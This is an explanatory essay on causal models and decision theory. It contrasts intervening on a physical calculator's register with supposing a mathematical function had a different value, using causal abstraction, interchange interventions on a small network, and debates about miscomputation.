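# Intervening on a Physical Instance of a Computation versus on a Mathematical Function's Value

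## Two different questions about a calculator's output

In the theory of causation, an intervention sets one part of a system to a chosen value, regardless of the value it would otherwise have had. The resulting changes show what that part affects. For example, an engineer can overwrite a number in a calculator's memory, and the screen will then show a wrong answer. Some work in decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose, relies on a similar-sounding supposition about mathematics, that a function has a value other than its actual one. Nobody can make this true, and it is not obvious what supposing it means.

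### The two calculators

Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, imagines two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune. Each has the job of multiplying 678 by 987 and displaying the result, and both display it at 5 p.m. on the same Tuesday, so that no signal could pass from one to the other in time. You have visited both machines beforehand and checked them transistor by transistor, but you have not done the multiplication yourself. All you know is that the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168. You cannot say which number will appear, yet you are quite sure that the same number will appear twice. (The product is 669,186.)

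Yudkowsky uses the pair to discuss uncertainty about arithmetic. They serve equally well for two questions about what would happen if something were different.

Suppose first that someone opens the Mongolian calculator just before 5 p.m. and writes 669,168 over the number in its output register, the memory that holds the result before it appears on the screen. The Mongolian screen then shows 669,168, but the screen on Neptune still shows 669,186 because nobody has touched that machine. The same would happen if the two calculators sat side by side on a desk with separate wiring.

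Now suppose instead that 678 × 987 were 669,168. No possible situation fits this supposition, though it seems that both screens should then change, since both calculators work properly and so show the product. A calculator could be faulty, its keypad could have the wrong labels, or people could write their digits in another order, but 678 rows of 987 beans would still not come to 669,168 beans.

Learning the answer is one of two things that are easy to mistake for the second supposition. If you see 669,186 on the Mongolian screen, you can conclude that Neptune's screen shows it too. Yudkowsky compares this to learning the colour of a sock near another star by looking at the other sock of the pair. Looking at the screen changes nothing on Neptune. If you knew that somebody had overwritten the register, you could infer nothing about Neptune from the Mongolian screen.

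The other is ignorance. Before doing the multiplication, you might reasonably give the two numbers even odds, and in that sense the product "might be" 669,168. Yudkowsky attributes this uncertainty to limited computing power, since a person who knew every logical consequence of their beliefs would have none of it. The even odds describe your uncertainty and don't imply that there is a possible situation in which the product is different.

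### Function, algorithm, computation, instance

Ordinary talk about "what the calculator computes" runs together four things that the two suppositions treat very differently.

A function is a mapping from inputs to outputs. Multiplication maps every pair of numbers to one number, and it necessarily maps 678 and 987 to 669,186. An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure that takes inputs, and different algorithms can compute the same function. For example, long multiplication and repeated addition share few steps but always give the same answers.

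Yudkowsky distinguishes an algorithm from a computation, which is an algorithm together with definite inputs. "Multiply by X" is an algorithm, a template for many computations. Setting X to 987 and supplying 678 as the input gives the fully specified computation 678 × 987, which has a single correct output. Yudkowsky warns that saying "computation" to mean "algorithm" can lead to paradox. The algorithm could have given a different answer, since entering 679 instead of 678 gives 670,173, but the computation 678 × 987 could not have had a different output. Yudkowsky makes it an assumption of the whole theory that the same computation always has the same output, and notes that humanity has yet to find a place where 2 + 2 = 5.

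An instance is a particular physical process, at a place and time, that carries out a computation. The story of the two calculators contains one computation and two instances. The instances need not resemble each other. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses a similar pair on opposite sides of the globe and allows the two to differ in design, as long as both work. An instance can fail, for example when a cosmic ray hits the circuitry, and a saboteur can tamper with it using a screwdriver, but neither can change the function.

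### Causal models and interventions

A causal model is a set of variables with a rule for each that gives its value from the values of others. Three variables are enough for the Mongolian calculator. Let K be the number somebody has entered on the keypad, R the number in the output register and D the number on the screen, and let the machine multiply whatever it receives by 987:

```
K := 678
R := K × 987
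D := R
```

The rules use := instead of the ordinary equals sign because they have a direction. Sjölander (2026) explains in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* that causation goes only from the right-hand side to the left. Running the model from the top gives K = 678, then R = 669,186, then D = 669,186.

An intervention replaces one variable's rule with a fixed value and leaves every other rule as it was. The usual notation, which comes from Judea Pearl's work on causal inference, is do(X = x). To overwrite the register is to perform do(R = 669,168):

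```
K := 678
R := 669,168
D := R
```

D is now 669,168, while K is still 678. Setting a variable changes its effects but not its causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates this with a gas grill, where the height of the flame normally depends on the gas and the igniter. A cook who pours in kerosene and drops a match on it sets the flame by another route. The meat cooks according to the new flame, and the gas knob stays where it was. With the calculator, reasoning backwards would not even yield a possible whole-number input, because 669,168 is not a multiple of 987.

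Sjölander also states a property that can be used to check the definition. If an intervention gives a variable the value it would have had anyway, every other variable keeps its value too. Here, do(R = 669,186) replaces the rule for R with a constant, but every number in the model stays the same.

We can answer the first question about the calculators formally by adding three more variables, K′, R′ and D′, for the machine on Neptune, with rules of the same form. No rule for a Neptune variable includes a Mongolian one, so do(R = 669,168) changes D and leaves D′ at 669,186, which matches the common-sense answer.

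For the second question, it is unclear which rule to replace. The model has variables for keypads, registers and screens, but none for the product of 678 and 987. Multiplication appears in it as the operation that the rules for R and R′ apply, and replacing either rule with a constant only tampers with a register. One could add a variable for the product, with arrows to both registers, as logical decision theorists roughly do. Much of the dispute is about whether setting that variable is an intervention in the sense just defined or a different operation written in the same notation.

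The difficulty may not be specific to this small model. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) use causal models to explain what it is for a physical system to carry out a computation. They count automata, Turing machines, Python programs and neural networks as computational models, since each has parts that can be treated as variables and held fixed. On a Turing machine, the variables are the cells of the tape, and intervening on a cell means fixing its symbol so that it can't be rewritten. They leave out recursive functions, a standard mathematical definition of what is computable, because these capture only which outputs go with which inputs, leaving no internal part to hold fixed.

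### Counterfactuals and counterpossibles

"If the Mongolian register had held 669,168, the Mongolian screen would have shown 669,168" is a counterfactual, a conditional about what would be the case if something false but possible were true. Philosophers often use the word more widely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) includes conditionals whose "if" part may be true, such as a doctor's remark that if Jones had taken arsenic, he would have shown exactly these symptoms. The narrower sense is the useful one here. With a causal model of a system, we can evaluate counterfactuals about that system by making the "if" part true through an intervention, running the model, and checking whether the rest holds.

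A counterpossible is a conditional whose "if" part could not be true. Kocurek's *Counterpossibles* sorts them by the kind of impossibility. The "if" part contradicts the nature of water in "If water were hydrogen peroxide, life would not exist", and it contradicts arithmetic in "If 678 × 987 were 669,168, both screens would show 669,168".

The trouble with counterpossibles comes from the standard account of what makes a counterfactual true. On that account, we take the possible worlds (complete ways that things could have been) where the "if" part holds, pick out those most like the actual world, and check whether the "then" part holds in all of them. When the "if" part is impossible, there are no worlds where the "then" part could fail, so the conditional counts as true by default. It would then be true that both screens would show 669,168 if that were the product, and also true that both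 screens would go blank. Williamson opens *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics* with a similar pair, "if whales were fish, their behaviour would be different" and "if whales were fish, their behaviour would be just as it is". The orthodox view makes both true, although they seem to conflict. Philosophers disagree about whether to accept that result or change the account, but such conditionals can't be used to compare options if all of them are true.

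English speakers can easily slide from a counterfactual to a counterpossible without noticing. Kocurek discusses an example of Vander Laan's in which a graduate student writes a program to look for a contradiction in the standard axioms of arithmetic and print "Contradiction!" if it finds one. The claim that if the program were to print this, arithmetic would be consistent sounds false, even though the computer could malfunction and print the word while arithmetic remained as consistent as before. It sounds false because the listener tacitly assumes that the computer works properly, in which case the program can print the word only if arithmetic really does contain a contradiction.

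"Suppose the calculator had answered 669,168" can be read in two ways. It can be about the machine, which could have given that answer because of a fault or tampering. But if the calculator has to be working properly, it could have given that answer only if the product itself were different.

### Why decision theorists need the second supposition

The ambiguity matters for decision theory because agents can be in the position of the calculators. In an example from Yudkowsky and Soares, an agent and her perfect psychological twin sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000; if both defect, each gets $1,000; if only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent should compare what her physical acts would cause. Her act has no effect on the other room, and defecting pays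 $1,000 more whatever the twin does, so she defects, and so does the twin. Under logical decision theories, of which the main ones are timeless (TDT), updateless (UDT) and functional decision theory (FDT), she should compare possible outputs of her decision procedure. The twin runs the same procedure, so she compares both cooperating with both defecting, and cooperates. Yudkowsky and Soares describe the difference using the distinction between a token, which is one particular occurrence, and a type, which is the general kind it belongs to. A CDT agent intervenes on the token "my action is *a*", and an FDT agent intervenes on the type. But if a decision function returns "cooperate" on a certain input, it does so by logical necessity, so a world where it returns "defect" on that input is as impossible as one where 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. FDT therefore requires agents to reason from counterpossibles,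 and Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a satisfactory account of such reasoning the theory's main drawback relative to CDT.

For the calculators, the CDT agent asks what follows from overwriting one register, while the FDT agent asks what follows if the product is different. The first question has a well-developed theory, called causal abstraction. A simpler causal model abstracts a detailed one when matched interventions on the two have matched effects, so claims about what an intervention would do carry over from one model to the other. This justifies an engineer in saying "if the result of the multiplication had been 669,168, the screen would have shown 669,168" without mentioning transistors.

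The engineer's sentence, though, is already close to the logical decision theorist's, since it mentions a multiplication and its result but not the hardware. The question is whether causal abstraction, the theory that backs the engineer's sentence, supports claims about a function's value or only claims about instances. If it supports both, FDT's supposition is as respectable as the engineer's. If it supports only claims about instances, "the result of the multiplication" just meant the contents of a register in Mongolia, and logical decision theorists need another basis for their supposition. They might overwrite every instance at once, set a variable in the agent's own model of the world, reason directly from the false equation, or replace the impossible supposition with a possible one that serves the same purpose.

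## How overwriting a register carries out an intervention in an abstract model

An engineer with a probe can reach only the transistors of the Mongolian calculator, and the three-variable model doesn't include them. Causal abstraction gives the conditions under which a change to the hardware counts as carrying out an intervention such as do(R = 669,168) in that model. To apply it to computers, we first need a way to treat a program as a causal model.

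### Programs as causal models

A program's registers can serve as variables, as the tape cells of a Turing machine do. Icard's *From Programs to Causal Models* defines an intervention on a program as an edit to its code. The edited program first writes the chosen values into the chosen cells. Then, before every instruction, it checks whether the current cell is one of those cells. If it is, the program carries out the rest of the instruction but leaves the cell's value unchanged. Ibeling and Icard's *On the Conditional Logic of Simulation Models* (2018) describes the same operation as setting the variables, then running the program while ignoring any attempt to write to them.

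Ignoring later writes matters because programs reuse memory. Suppose the calculator multiplies by adding 987 to a register 678 times, with N counting the additions:

```
R := 0
N := 0
while N < 678:
    R := R + 987
    N := N + 1
D := R
```

If someone writes 0 into R after 300 additions and then leaves the machine alone, it performs the other 378 additions and the screen shows 373,086. If they hold R at 0 throughout, as Icard's definition requires, the screen shows 0. An engineer could call either procedure overwriting the register.

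Holding a cell throughout a run can also do something that an intervention on a set of equations never does. With equations, Sjölander's check applies: setting a variable to the value it would have had anyway leaves everything else alone. In a normal run of this program, N finishes at 678. But if someone holds N at 678 from the start, the loop never begins, R stays at 0, and the screen shows 0 instead of 669,186. (If they hold it at 5, the loop never ends and no answer appears.)

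Icard illustrates the effect with three neighbours. If Alf were in trouble, Bea and Cam would each like to help, but neither wants to go if the other is already going. On hearing of the trouble, each looks once to see whether the other is there. If not, they start getting ready and don't look again. Every variable starts at 0:

```
if Alf = 1 and Cam = 0 then Bea_plans := 1
if Alf = 1 and Bea = 0 then Cam_plans := 1
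Bea := Bea_plans
Cam := Cam_plans
```

Setting Alf to 1 sends both neighbours, Bea and Cam, to help. Setting both Alf and Bea to 1 keeps Cam at home, because Cam sees Bea going from the outset, even though Bea would have ended up at 1 anyway. Icard writes that "structural equations do not simulate; they describe", and such equations can't produce this pair of results, because a solution in which all three are 1 is still a solution after we replace Bea's rule with the constant 1.

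Giving each cell a separate variable for each moment removes the oddity, because "Bea is going at the start" and "Bea is going at the end" are then different variables. Ibeling and Icard think requiring this in general is too strict, partly because people often use programs whose internal timing they don't know. Their example is an image generator that might produce clouds and blue sky when prompted for a cityscape, but no clouds when prompted for a cityscape with a blue sky.

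If you have checked a calculator transistor by transistor, you know the timing, and it is better to use it. *On Open-Universe Causal Reasoning* (Ibeling and Icard, 2019) identifies a class of programs that behave like equations. These programs write each variable at most once, pass Sjölander's check, and give every variable a value under any computable intervention. Their variables can also be ordered so that each one influences only later ones. Each such program has a computable set of equations that gives the same answers under every computable intervention, and the reverse also holds. *Probabilistic Reasoning across the Causal Hierarchy* (2020) extends the equivalence to programs that also read random bits.

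Repeated addition fits these conditions if each running total has its own register:

```
R0 := 0
Rn := Rn-1 + 987     for n = 1, ..., 678
D  := R678
```

The intervention do(R300 = 0) corresponds to the interruption that leads to 373,086, while do(R678 = 669,168) leaves R677 at 668,199 and puts 669,168 on the screen. The variable R in the three-variable model is R678, the register's value when the computation ends.

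### Two routes to the same result

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, give a one-line condition for a simple model to describe the same causal situation as a detailed one. With Run in place of their Solve, it is:

```
τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))
```

L is the low-level model, here the calculator's hardware, and H is the high-level model, with variables K, R and D. The letter i stands for a low-level intervention, L_i for the low-level model after i, and Run(L_i) for the values that all the variables in L_i take. The map τ (tau) translates a complete low-level state into a complete high-level state, and ω (omega) translates a low-level intervention into a high-level one.

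The left side comes from changing the hardware, letting it run and redescribing the result, while the right side comes from redescribing the change, making it in the simple model and running that model. If the two sides agree for every intervention that ω covers, H is an exact transformation of L.

Suppose the calculator's output register has 20 bits, each of them a variable in L, and τ reads them as a binary number:

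```
669,186 = 1010 0011 0110 0000 0010
669,168 = 1010 0011 0101 1111 0000
```

To carry out do(R = 669,168), the engineer sets all 20 bits to the values in the lower row. Only seven differ from what the multiplication would have produced, but the engineer must hold the other 13 in place too, because some of them could change if someone keyed in a different number.

Both maps are partial, so they can leave cases out. If a bit's voltage sits halfway between the levels for 0 and 1, the register holds no number for τ to return. If an engineer cuts the power lead, ω need not map that action to any setting of K, R or D.

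The maps are also surjective, so every state of H is the translation of some state of L, and every high-level intervention under consideration is the translation of some low-level one. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) shows what can go wrong without this requirement. Any model can be extended with a switch that influences everything else in it. With the switch at 1, the new model works exactly like the old one, and with the switch at 0 it can behave in any way at all. If τ maps every state of the old model to a state with the switch at 1, the two routes agree for every intervention on the original variables. The new model then counts as an abstraction of the old one, even though it contains many possibilities that the old one lacks.

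Requiring τ to be surjective rules this out, since no low-level state translates into a high-level state with the switch at 0. The same requirement applies when a variable for the product of 678 and 987 is added to a model of the calculators. If the variable can take the value 669,168, some hardware state must translate into that value.

In constructive abstraction, the most useful kind of exact transformation, each high-level variable has its own non-empty group of low-level variables. The groups don't overlap, and some low-level variables may belong to no group. Geiger and colleagues prove that any such abstraction can be built from three operations: dropping variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values into one. For the calculator, this means ignoring the wires that carry digits during the multiplication, treating 20 bits as one number, and treating slightly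 different voltages as the same bit.

### The XNOR circuit and a small network

A calculator's register was designed to hold a number, so it is no surprise that the two routes agree. Neural networks are a harder case because nobody labels their parts. Geiger, Harding and Icard use a small logic circuit to show what it takes for a network to carry out a given computation. The circuit has four inputs, each 0 or 1, and decides whether two pairs are alike in being equal or unequal:

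```
B1 := 1 if A1 = A2, otherwise 0
B2 := 1 if A3 = A4, otherwise 0
C  := 1 if B1 = B2, otherwise 0
```

Each rule is an XNOR, the logical operation that gives 1 when its two inputs match. If all four inputs are 0, both pairs match, so B1 and B2 are 1 and C is 1. The intervention do(B2 = 0) changes C to 0 but leaves the inputs and B1 unchanged.

A hand-wired network can do the same job with arithmetic. The wiring here follows that of a larger network from Geiger and colleagues, reduced to single-bit inputs. ReLU, a standard operation in neural networks, replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves other numbers unchanged.

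```
H1 := ReLU(X1 − X2)        H2 := ReLU(X2 − X1)
H3 := ReLU(X3 − X4)        H4 := ReLU(X4 − X3)

G1 := ReLU((H1 + H2) − (H3 + H4))
G2 := ReLU((H3 + H4) − (H1 + H2))
G3 := ReLU(H1 + H2)
G4 := ReLU(H3 + H4)

Y  := G1 + G2 − 0.99·G3 − 0.99·G4
```

H1 and H2 are both 0 when the first two inputs match. Otherwise, one of them is 1, and which one depends on which input is larger. H3 and H4 work the same way for the other two inputs. τ translates a state of the network into a state of the circuit. It maps the X's to the A's, (H1, H2) to B1, and (H3, H4) to B2. For both pairs, (0,0) becomes 1, and (1,0) and (0,1) become 0. τ drops the four G's and sets C to 0 if Y is positive and to 1 otherwise.

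With all inputs at 0, every number in the network is 0, so C is 1. If we replace the hidden pair (H3, H4) = (0,0) with (1,0) and run the rest of the network, G1 is 0, G2 is 1, G3 is 0 and G4 is 1, so Y is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01. Y is positive, so C is 0.

| | (H1, H2) | (H3, H4) | Y | Network read through τ | Circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | (0,0) | (0,0) | 0 | B1 = 1, B2 = 1, C = 1 | B1 = 1, B2 = 1, C = 1 |
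| Overwrite the pair; do(B2 = 0) | (0,0) | (1,0) | 0.01 | B1 = 1, B2 = 0, C = 0 | B1 = 1, B2 = 0, C = 0 |

Writing in (0,1), the other hidden pair that stands for a mismatch, would have had the same effect, so two different overwrites carry out the same abstract intervention. If the two pairs had led to different outputs, it would have been a mistake to treat both as B2 = 0. Beckers and Halpern illustrate the general point by noting that it is wrong to replace X, Y and Z with the single variable X + Y + Z if settings with the same sum lead to different outcomes.

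If both pairs are mismatched, G1 and G2 are 0 and the two −0.99 terms make Y equal −1.98, which correctly gives C = 1. If the terms were added instead of subtracted, Y would be 1.98 and the answer would be wrong. For inputs of 0 and 1, the network would work just as well without these terms. They are useful in the larger network, where the inputs are shapes encoded as pairs of decimal numbers. Two mismatched pairs of shapes can then differ by different amounts, which makes G1 + G2 positive, and the subtraction brings the total back below 0.

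### Which changes to the hardware count

The pair (1,0) was chosen because the network produces it when the input is 0, 0, 1, 0. Geiger and colleagues call an overwrite chosen this way an interchange intervention. You run the system on one input, the source, and record what some part of it contains. Then you run it on another input, the base, and overwrite that part with the recorded contents. You do the same with the matching variable in the circuit. Here the base is 0, 0, 0, 0 and the source is 0, 0, 1, 0, which makes B2 equal to 0.

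Interchange interventions also determine how to translate the hidden values. The values of H3 and H4 on a given input translate into the value of B2 on that input. The pair (1,1) has no translation because H3 and H4 are never both positive. If two inputs left the same numbers in H3 and H4 but gave different values for B2, no translation would work, and the circuit would not be an abstraction of the network under that grouping.

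The larger network takes four shapes as input, each of three possible kinds, so it has 81 possible inputs. In one test, the base input is two pentagons followed by a triangle and a square. Only the first pair matches, so the answer is False. Replacing the values in the part of the network that handles the second pair with those from a run where that pair was two triangles changes the answer to True, as it does in the abstract algorithm. When the test replaces both hidden parts, each from its own source, a base and two sources can be combined in 81³ = 531,441 ways. Geiger and colleagues used a program to check that the network and the algorithm agree in every case.

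This method doesn't cover the overwrite of the Mongolian register. Since 669,168 is not a multiple of 987, no source run puts that number in the register. Interchange interventions on this machine could support claims about 670,173, which appears when the input is 679, but not about 669,168. To cover the overwrite, the engineer could let both factors vary, since 16 × 41,823 is 669,168. Or she could rely on the binary reading of the register, which assigns a number to every 20-bit pattern, whether or not the machine would produce it.

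Some overwrites have no counterpart in the abstract model. Suppose the engineer sets only the first 12 bits of the register, to 1010 0011 0101, and the multiplication still determines the other eight. The register then holds 668,930 with 678 on the keypad and 669,149 with 679. No single intervention do(R = r) gives both results. For this reason, Geiger and colleagues define ω only for overwrites that set every low-level variable in a group.

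Whether an overwrite is half-finished depends on the variables of the abstract model. Geiger and colleagues also describe an operation that changes one decimal digit of a number and lets the usual rule determine the others. On the Mongolian calculator, setting the tens digit to 6 and the units digit to 8 turns 669,186 into 669,168. With 679 on the keypad, the same edits turn 670,173 into 670,168. These edits do not intervene on R, but they do carry out interventions in a model with a separate variable for each digit. As interventions should, edits to different digits can come in either order, and a second edit to the same digit overrides the first.

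Trained neural networks often need this flexibility because the abstract variables may be spread across many neurons, so the matching change isn't an overwrite of particular neurons. Geiger and colleagues describe a network trained on the shapes task. The algorithm was an abstraction of this network only after researchers learned a rotation of the hidden layer's coordinates. The choice of permitted translations matters because, without restrictions, a network can count as implementing any algorithm. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) is about this problem.

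Beckers and Halpern's causal models include, besides variables and rules, an explicit set of allowed interventions, for example those that somebody can carry out or cares about. In one example, 99 voters fall into three groups of 33, and a campaign can run either or both of two advertisements. The high-level model keeps only each group's total vote and the winner. Running an advertisement means the same thing in both models, but making voter 3 vote in favour has no clear high-level counterpart, so the low-level model must not allow it.

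A freely chosen ω can hide real differences between models. Beckers and Halpern compare a model in which X2 copies X1 with a model in which X1 and X2 are independent. If the copying model allows only interventions that set X1, and the independent model allows only interventions that set both variables to the same value, each model is an exact transformation of the other. Setting only X1 in both models would distinguish them.

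They therefore derive ω from τ, using τ to translate every complete low-level state compatible with an overwrite. If the resulting high-level states are exactly those compatible with some setting of high-level variables, that setting is the matching intervention. Otherwise ω is undefined for that overwrite. Setting the first 12 bits of the register is compatible with 256 numbers, from 668,928 to 669,183, so this rule also gives it no high-level counterpart.

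Interventions still need to be restricted when ω is derived. Beckers and Halpern describe an object by its velocity v, height h and mass m at the low level, and by its kinetic energy ½mv² and potential energy 9.81mh at the high level. If v, h and m are all 1, the energies are 0.5 and 9.81. Setting the mass to 2 changes them to 1 and 19.62. But setting the mass alone rules out no high-level state, since a suitable velocity and height can give any pair of energies whatever the mass. The derived ω therefore translates this intervention as doing nothing, which leaves the energies in the high-level model at 0.5 and 9.81. The energy model is still a good abstraction if the allowed interventions are doing nothing and setting velocity, height and mass together.

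The choice of high-level variables can also restrict which interventions are possible, because defining a variable does not guarantee that one can intervene on it alone. Suppose the low-level variables are the pixels of a 100 × 100 grid, each black or white. One high-level variable counts the black pixels in the upper half, and another counts those in the left half. The halves share a quarter of the grid, so the counts can never differ by more than 2,500. No change to the pixels sets one count while leaving the other free to take any value, so the only high-level interventions with a low-level counterpart set both counts at once, to compatible values.

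### Predictions from a passed test

The strength of the evidence from a passed test depends on which interventions the test allowed. Beckers and Halpern note that if the only allowed intervention is doing nothing, and each model has a single fixed starting point, two unrelated models can each be an exact transformation of the other. Allowing changes to the inputs is better, but it still would not distinguish long multiplication from repeated addition. An engineer could overwrite the running total of 300 × 987 in a repeated-addition machine, but a long-multiplication machine never forms that total.

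If the two routes agree for every intervention that ω covers, you can use the abstract model to predict what the detailed system would do after any of those interventions. For example, you can find out what the network would do with its second hidden pair at (1,0) by looking at the circuit with B2 at 0, without calculating any G's. For larger systems, researchers usually get only partial agreement. One measure of agreement is interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion of interchange interventions after which the system and the abstract model give the same output. If the accuracy is below 100%, the abstract model's prediction may be wrong for the next intervention somebody tries.

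L is itself a model, so a prediction about an actual machine also depends on L describing that machine correctly. If a loose wire connects the register to the wrong part of the screen and L omits the wire, a proof that the two routes agree doesn't show what the machine will do.

These predictions are about the system that the low-level variables come from, however abstract H is. Geiger and colleagues show this with bubble sort, which sorts a list by repeatedly comparing neighbouring items and swapping those in the wrong order. Their detailed model has a variable for every comparison in every pass through the list. They simplify it in stages until the only remaining rules take an unsorted list to a sorted one. The final model looks like the sorting function, but each of its output variables still stands for a group of low-level variables, the contents of one position in the list over successive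 passes. Changing an output variable's value means changing those contents.

The engineer's sentence about the result of the multiplication is supported in the same way. It predicts what will appear on the Mongolian screen if somebody sets the register's 20 bits to 669,168, whether or not a machine in that state is still multiplying. If L also includes the calculator on Neptune, ω maps the change in the Mongolian bits to do(R = 669,168), which doesn't intervene on R′, so the prediction for Neptune's screen doesn't change.

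## Why the overwrite does not change the function's value

When an engineer holds the Mongolian register at 669,168, the screen shows what the abstract model predicts, but the prediction doesn't determine what the machine is doing. It might be multiplying incorrectly, computing some other function correctly, or no longer computing at all. Philosophers discuss such cases under the name of miscomputation and disagree about which description is correct, but 678 × 987 is 669,186 whichever description is correct.

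### What an overwritten calculator is doing

Gualtiero Piccinini, a philosopher of computation, treats a digital computer as a mechanism whose function is to transform strings of digits according to a rule. By his definition, the computer miscomputes if it departs from the procedure it is supposed to follow and so fails to reach the correct output. For example, a logic gate might be meant to perform AND, which gives 1 only when both inputs are 1, but perform NAND, which always gives the opposite answer. Dewhurst (2020), in *There Is No Such Thing As Miscomputation*, reports this definition and argues that nothing meets it.

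The disagreement is partly about whose mistakes count. Piccinini judges a machine against its designer's intentions, its blueprint or what the factory built, and also counts mistakes by programmers and users. Fresco and Primiero (2013), in *Miscomputation*, classify malfunction as only one type of miscomputation. They distinguish errors of functioning, where a part of the machine fails, from errors of design, where the parts work but somebody designed or programmed the machine badly.

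The overwrite resembles an error of functioning, except that somebody causes it on purpose. The Mongolian screen is wrong by 18 because the product is still 669,186. If the engineer had changed the product itself to 669,168, the Mongolian screen would be right and the untouched screen on Neptune would be wrong. We can call the Mongolian output an error only by comparing it with the value the function still has.

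Dewhurst thinks the machine makes no error. A component has no access to its designer's intentions, and it follows a rule only in the sense that its physical structure determines how it responds to inputs. Suppose the voltage threshold of an AND gate drifts until the gate outputs 1 whenever either input is 1. The hardware is faulty, but the gate now computes OR correctly. If the whole machine catches fire, it isn't miscomputing either, because it has stopped computing. Dewhurst used to accept that hardware failures could be miscomputations.

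Dewhurst's argument, applied to the calculator, favours the second description. While the engineer holds the register, the screen shows 669,168 whatever anyone types, so the machine computes a constant function of the keypad. That description is less natural if the engineer writes the number once, just before 5 p.m., and the machine multiplies properly again at the next entry. One could also say that the machine computed nothing from its input for that one answer, since the number on the screen didn't depend on the keypad. Multiplication is unaffected under any of these descriptions. Two functions are different if they give different outputs for even one input, so a machine that switches from multiplying to showing a constant computes a different function, and neither function changes.

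The dispute is partly about words. As Dewhurst describes it, Tucker distinguishes a mechanism's proper function, which depends on things like its designer's intentions, from its actual function, which depends only on its physical structure. For Tucker, a miscomputation is a mismatch between the two. Dewhurst agrees that such mismatches explain what people usually call miscomputation, but would use the word "computation" only for the actual function. The overwrite changes the calculator's actual function but not its proper function. Dewhurst's remarks on malware fit deliberate tampering even better, since an infected computer malfunctions from its owner's point of view but works well from the virus writer's.

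Geiger, Harding and Icard say that part of a system represents a property only if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information, and the part can misrepresent the property. If the last two inputs of the XNOR circuit stand for facial expressions, with 1 for a smile, then B2 should be 1 when both faces are smiling. Setting it to 0 makes it misrepresent the expressions as different, and the circuit's output can then be wrong too, but the faces have not changed. Similarly, a register that holds 669,168 when 678 is on the keypad misrepresents the product, which is possible only because the register's contents and the product are different things.

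We can't always use causal abstraction alone to distinguish a mistake from the correct running of another algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard imagine a network that matches the circuit except on one pair of unequal inputs, which it treats as equal. A second circuit, with that exception written into its rule for B2, describes the network perfectly. To say that the network makes a mistake, we need a reason to prefer the first circuit, such as its simplicity or the fact that a larger system treats the network's answer for that pair as an error and corrects it. The two inputs are unequal whichever circuit we choose.

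### Three ways to add a variable for the product

A more general result follows from the definitions of causal abstraction published by Geiger and colleagues and by Beckers and Halpern, although neither paper states it as a theorem. Let f be multiplication by 987, let x be 678, and suppose somebody adds a variable F to the high-level model H to stand for f(x). Every variable in a causal model has a range of possible values, and an intervention sets the variable to one of them, so the possible meanings of do(F = 669,168) depend on the range of F.

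If F's range contains only 669,186, the only available intervention on F is do(F = 669,186). This leaves the model unchanged, because it replaces a rule that could only give 669,186 with the constant 669,186. The expression do(F = 669,168) doesn't describe an intervention on this model, because 669,168 is not in F's range.

A variable with one value also can't cause anything in the model. Under the definition Geiger and colleagues use, an arrow goes from Y to X only if changing Y would change X in some setting of the other variables. F has no second value, so no arrow leaves it, and the arrows from the product to both registers disappear.

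**F has a second value, and τ is surjective.** If F's range also includes 669,168, surjectivity requires some state of the hardware model L to translate into F = 669,168. In a constructive abstraction, this state is a setting of the low-level variables grouped under F, so F describes those parts of the hardware. They can be in that state, but 678 × 987 can't equal 669,168. F therefore stands for something a machine does, such as holding a number in a register or showing it on a screen, rather than for the product.

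The part that F describes need not be easy to point to. Geiger, Harding and Icard give the example of a circuit that does the same job as the XNOR circuit but has no component for B2:

```
E1 := 1 if A1 = A2, otherwise 0
E2 := 1 if the two pairs are alike, otherwise 0
C  := E2
```

E2 is computed directly from the four inputs, but we can still recover B2, which is 1 exactly when E1 and E2 are equal. To carry out do(B2 = 0), an engineer would rewire the circuit so that E2 is always the opposite of E1. B2 is more a reconstruction than a component here, but it still describes the circuit's state, and changing it still means changing the circuit.

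F could also have several values for the less suspicious reason that the number on the keypad varies. F would be 669,186 when K is 678 and 670,173 when K is 679. However, the states of a standard causal model include every combination of its variables' values, so one state of H has K at 678 and F at 670,173. For τ to be surjective, some hardware state must map to that one. Such a hardware state exists if F is the register, because somebody can overwrite it, but not if F is the product of 987 and the number on the keypad.

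A modeller could try to avoid this conclusion by adding F, with both its values, to L as well. τ would copy F from one model to the other, and every condition in the definitions would hold. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe implementation as a relation between two abstract objects, both causal models, and say that any precise claim about a physical system must start by representing it as a causal model. But L was supposed to represent the calculators, and nothing in them corresponds to its new variable. The derivation therefore needs the premise that every state of L is one the hardware could be in, which the definitions don't include.

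**F has a second value, and τ is not surjective.** Suppose instead that F can be 669,168 in H, although no hardware state translates into that value. Then no hardware intervention can translate into do(F = 669,168) either, because running the hardware after such an intervention would have to give a state that τ translates into F = 669,168. The abstraction condition compares the two models only for hardware interventions that ω translates. It therefore never applies to do(F = 669,168), and the modeller can give that intervention any effects.

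Two models of the calculators show how much freedom this leaves. Both keypads stay at 678, and primes mark the machine on Neptune:

```
Model A              Model B
F  := 669,186        F  := 669,186
R  := F              R  := F
R′ := F              R′ := 669,186
D  := R              D  := R
D′ := R′             D′ := R′
```

If nobody interferes, both models correctly show 669,186 on both screens. They also match the hardware if somebody overwrites either register, both registers or a screen. They differ only on do(F = 669,168), which changes both screens in Model A and only the Mongolian screen in Model B. A logical decision theorist wants Model A, which does look more sensible. But both models pass every test available in causal abstraction, so the reason for preferring A must come from outside that theory.

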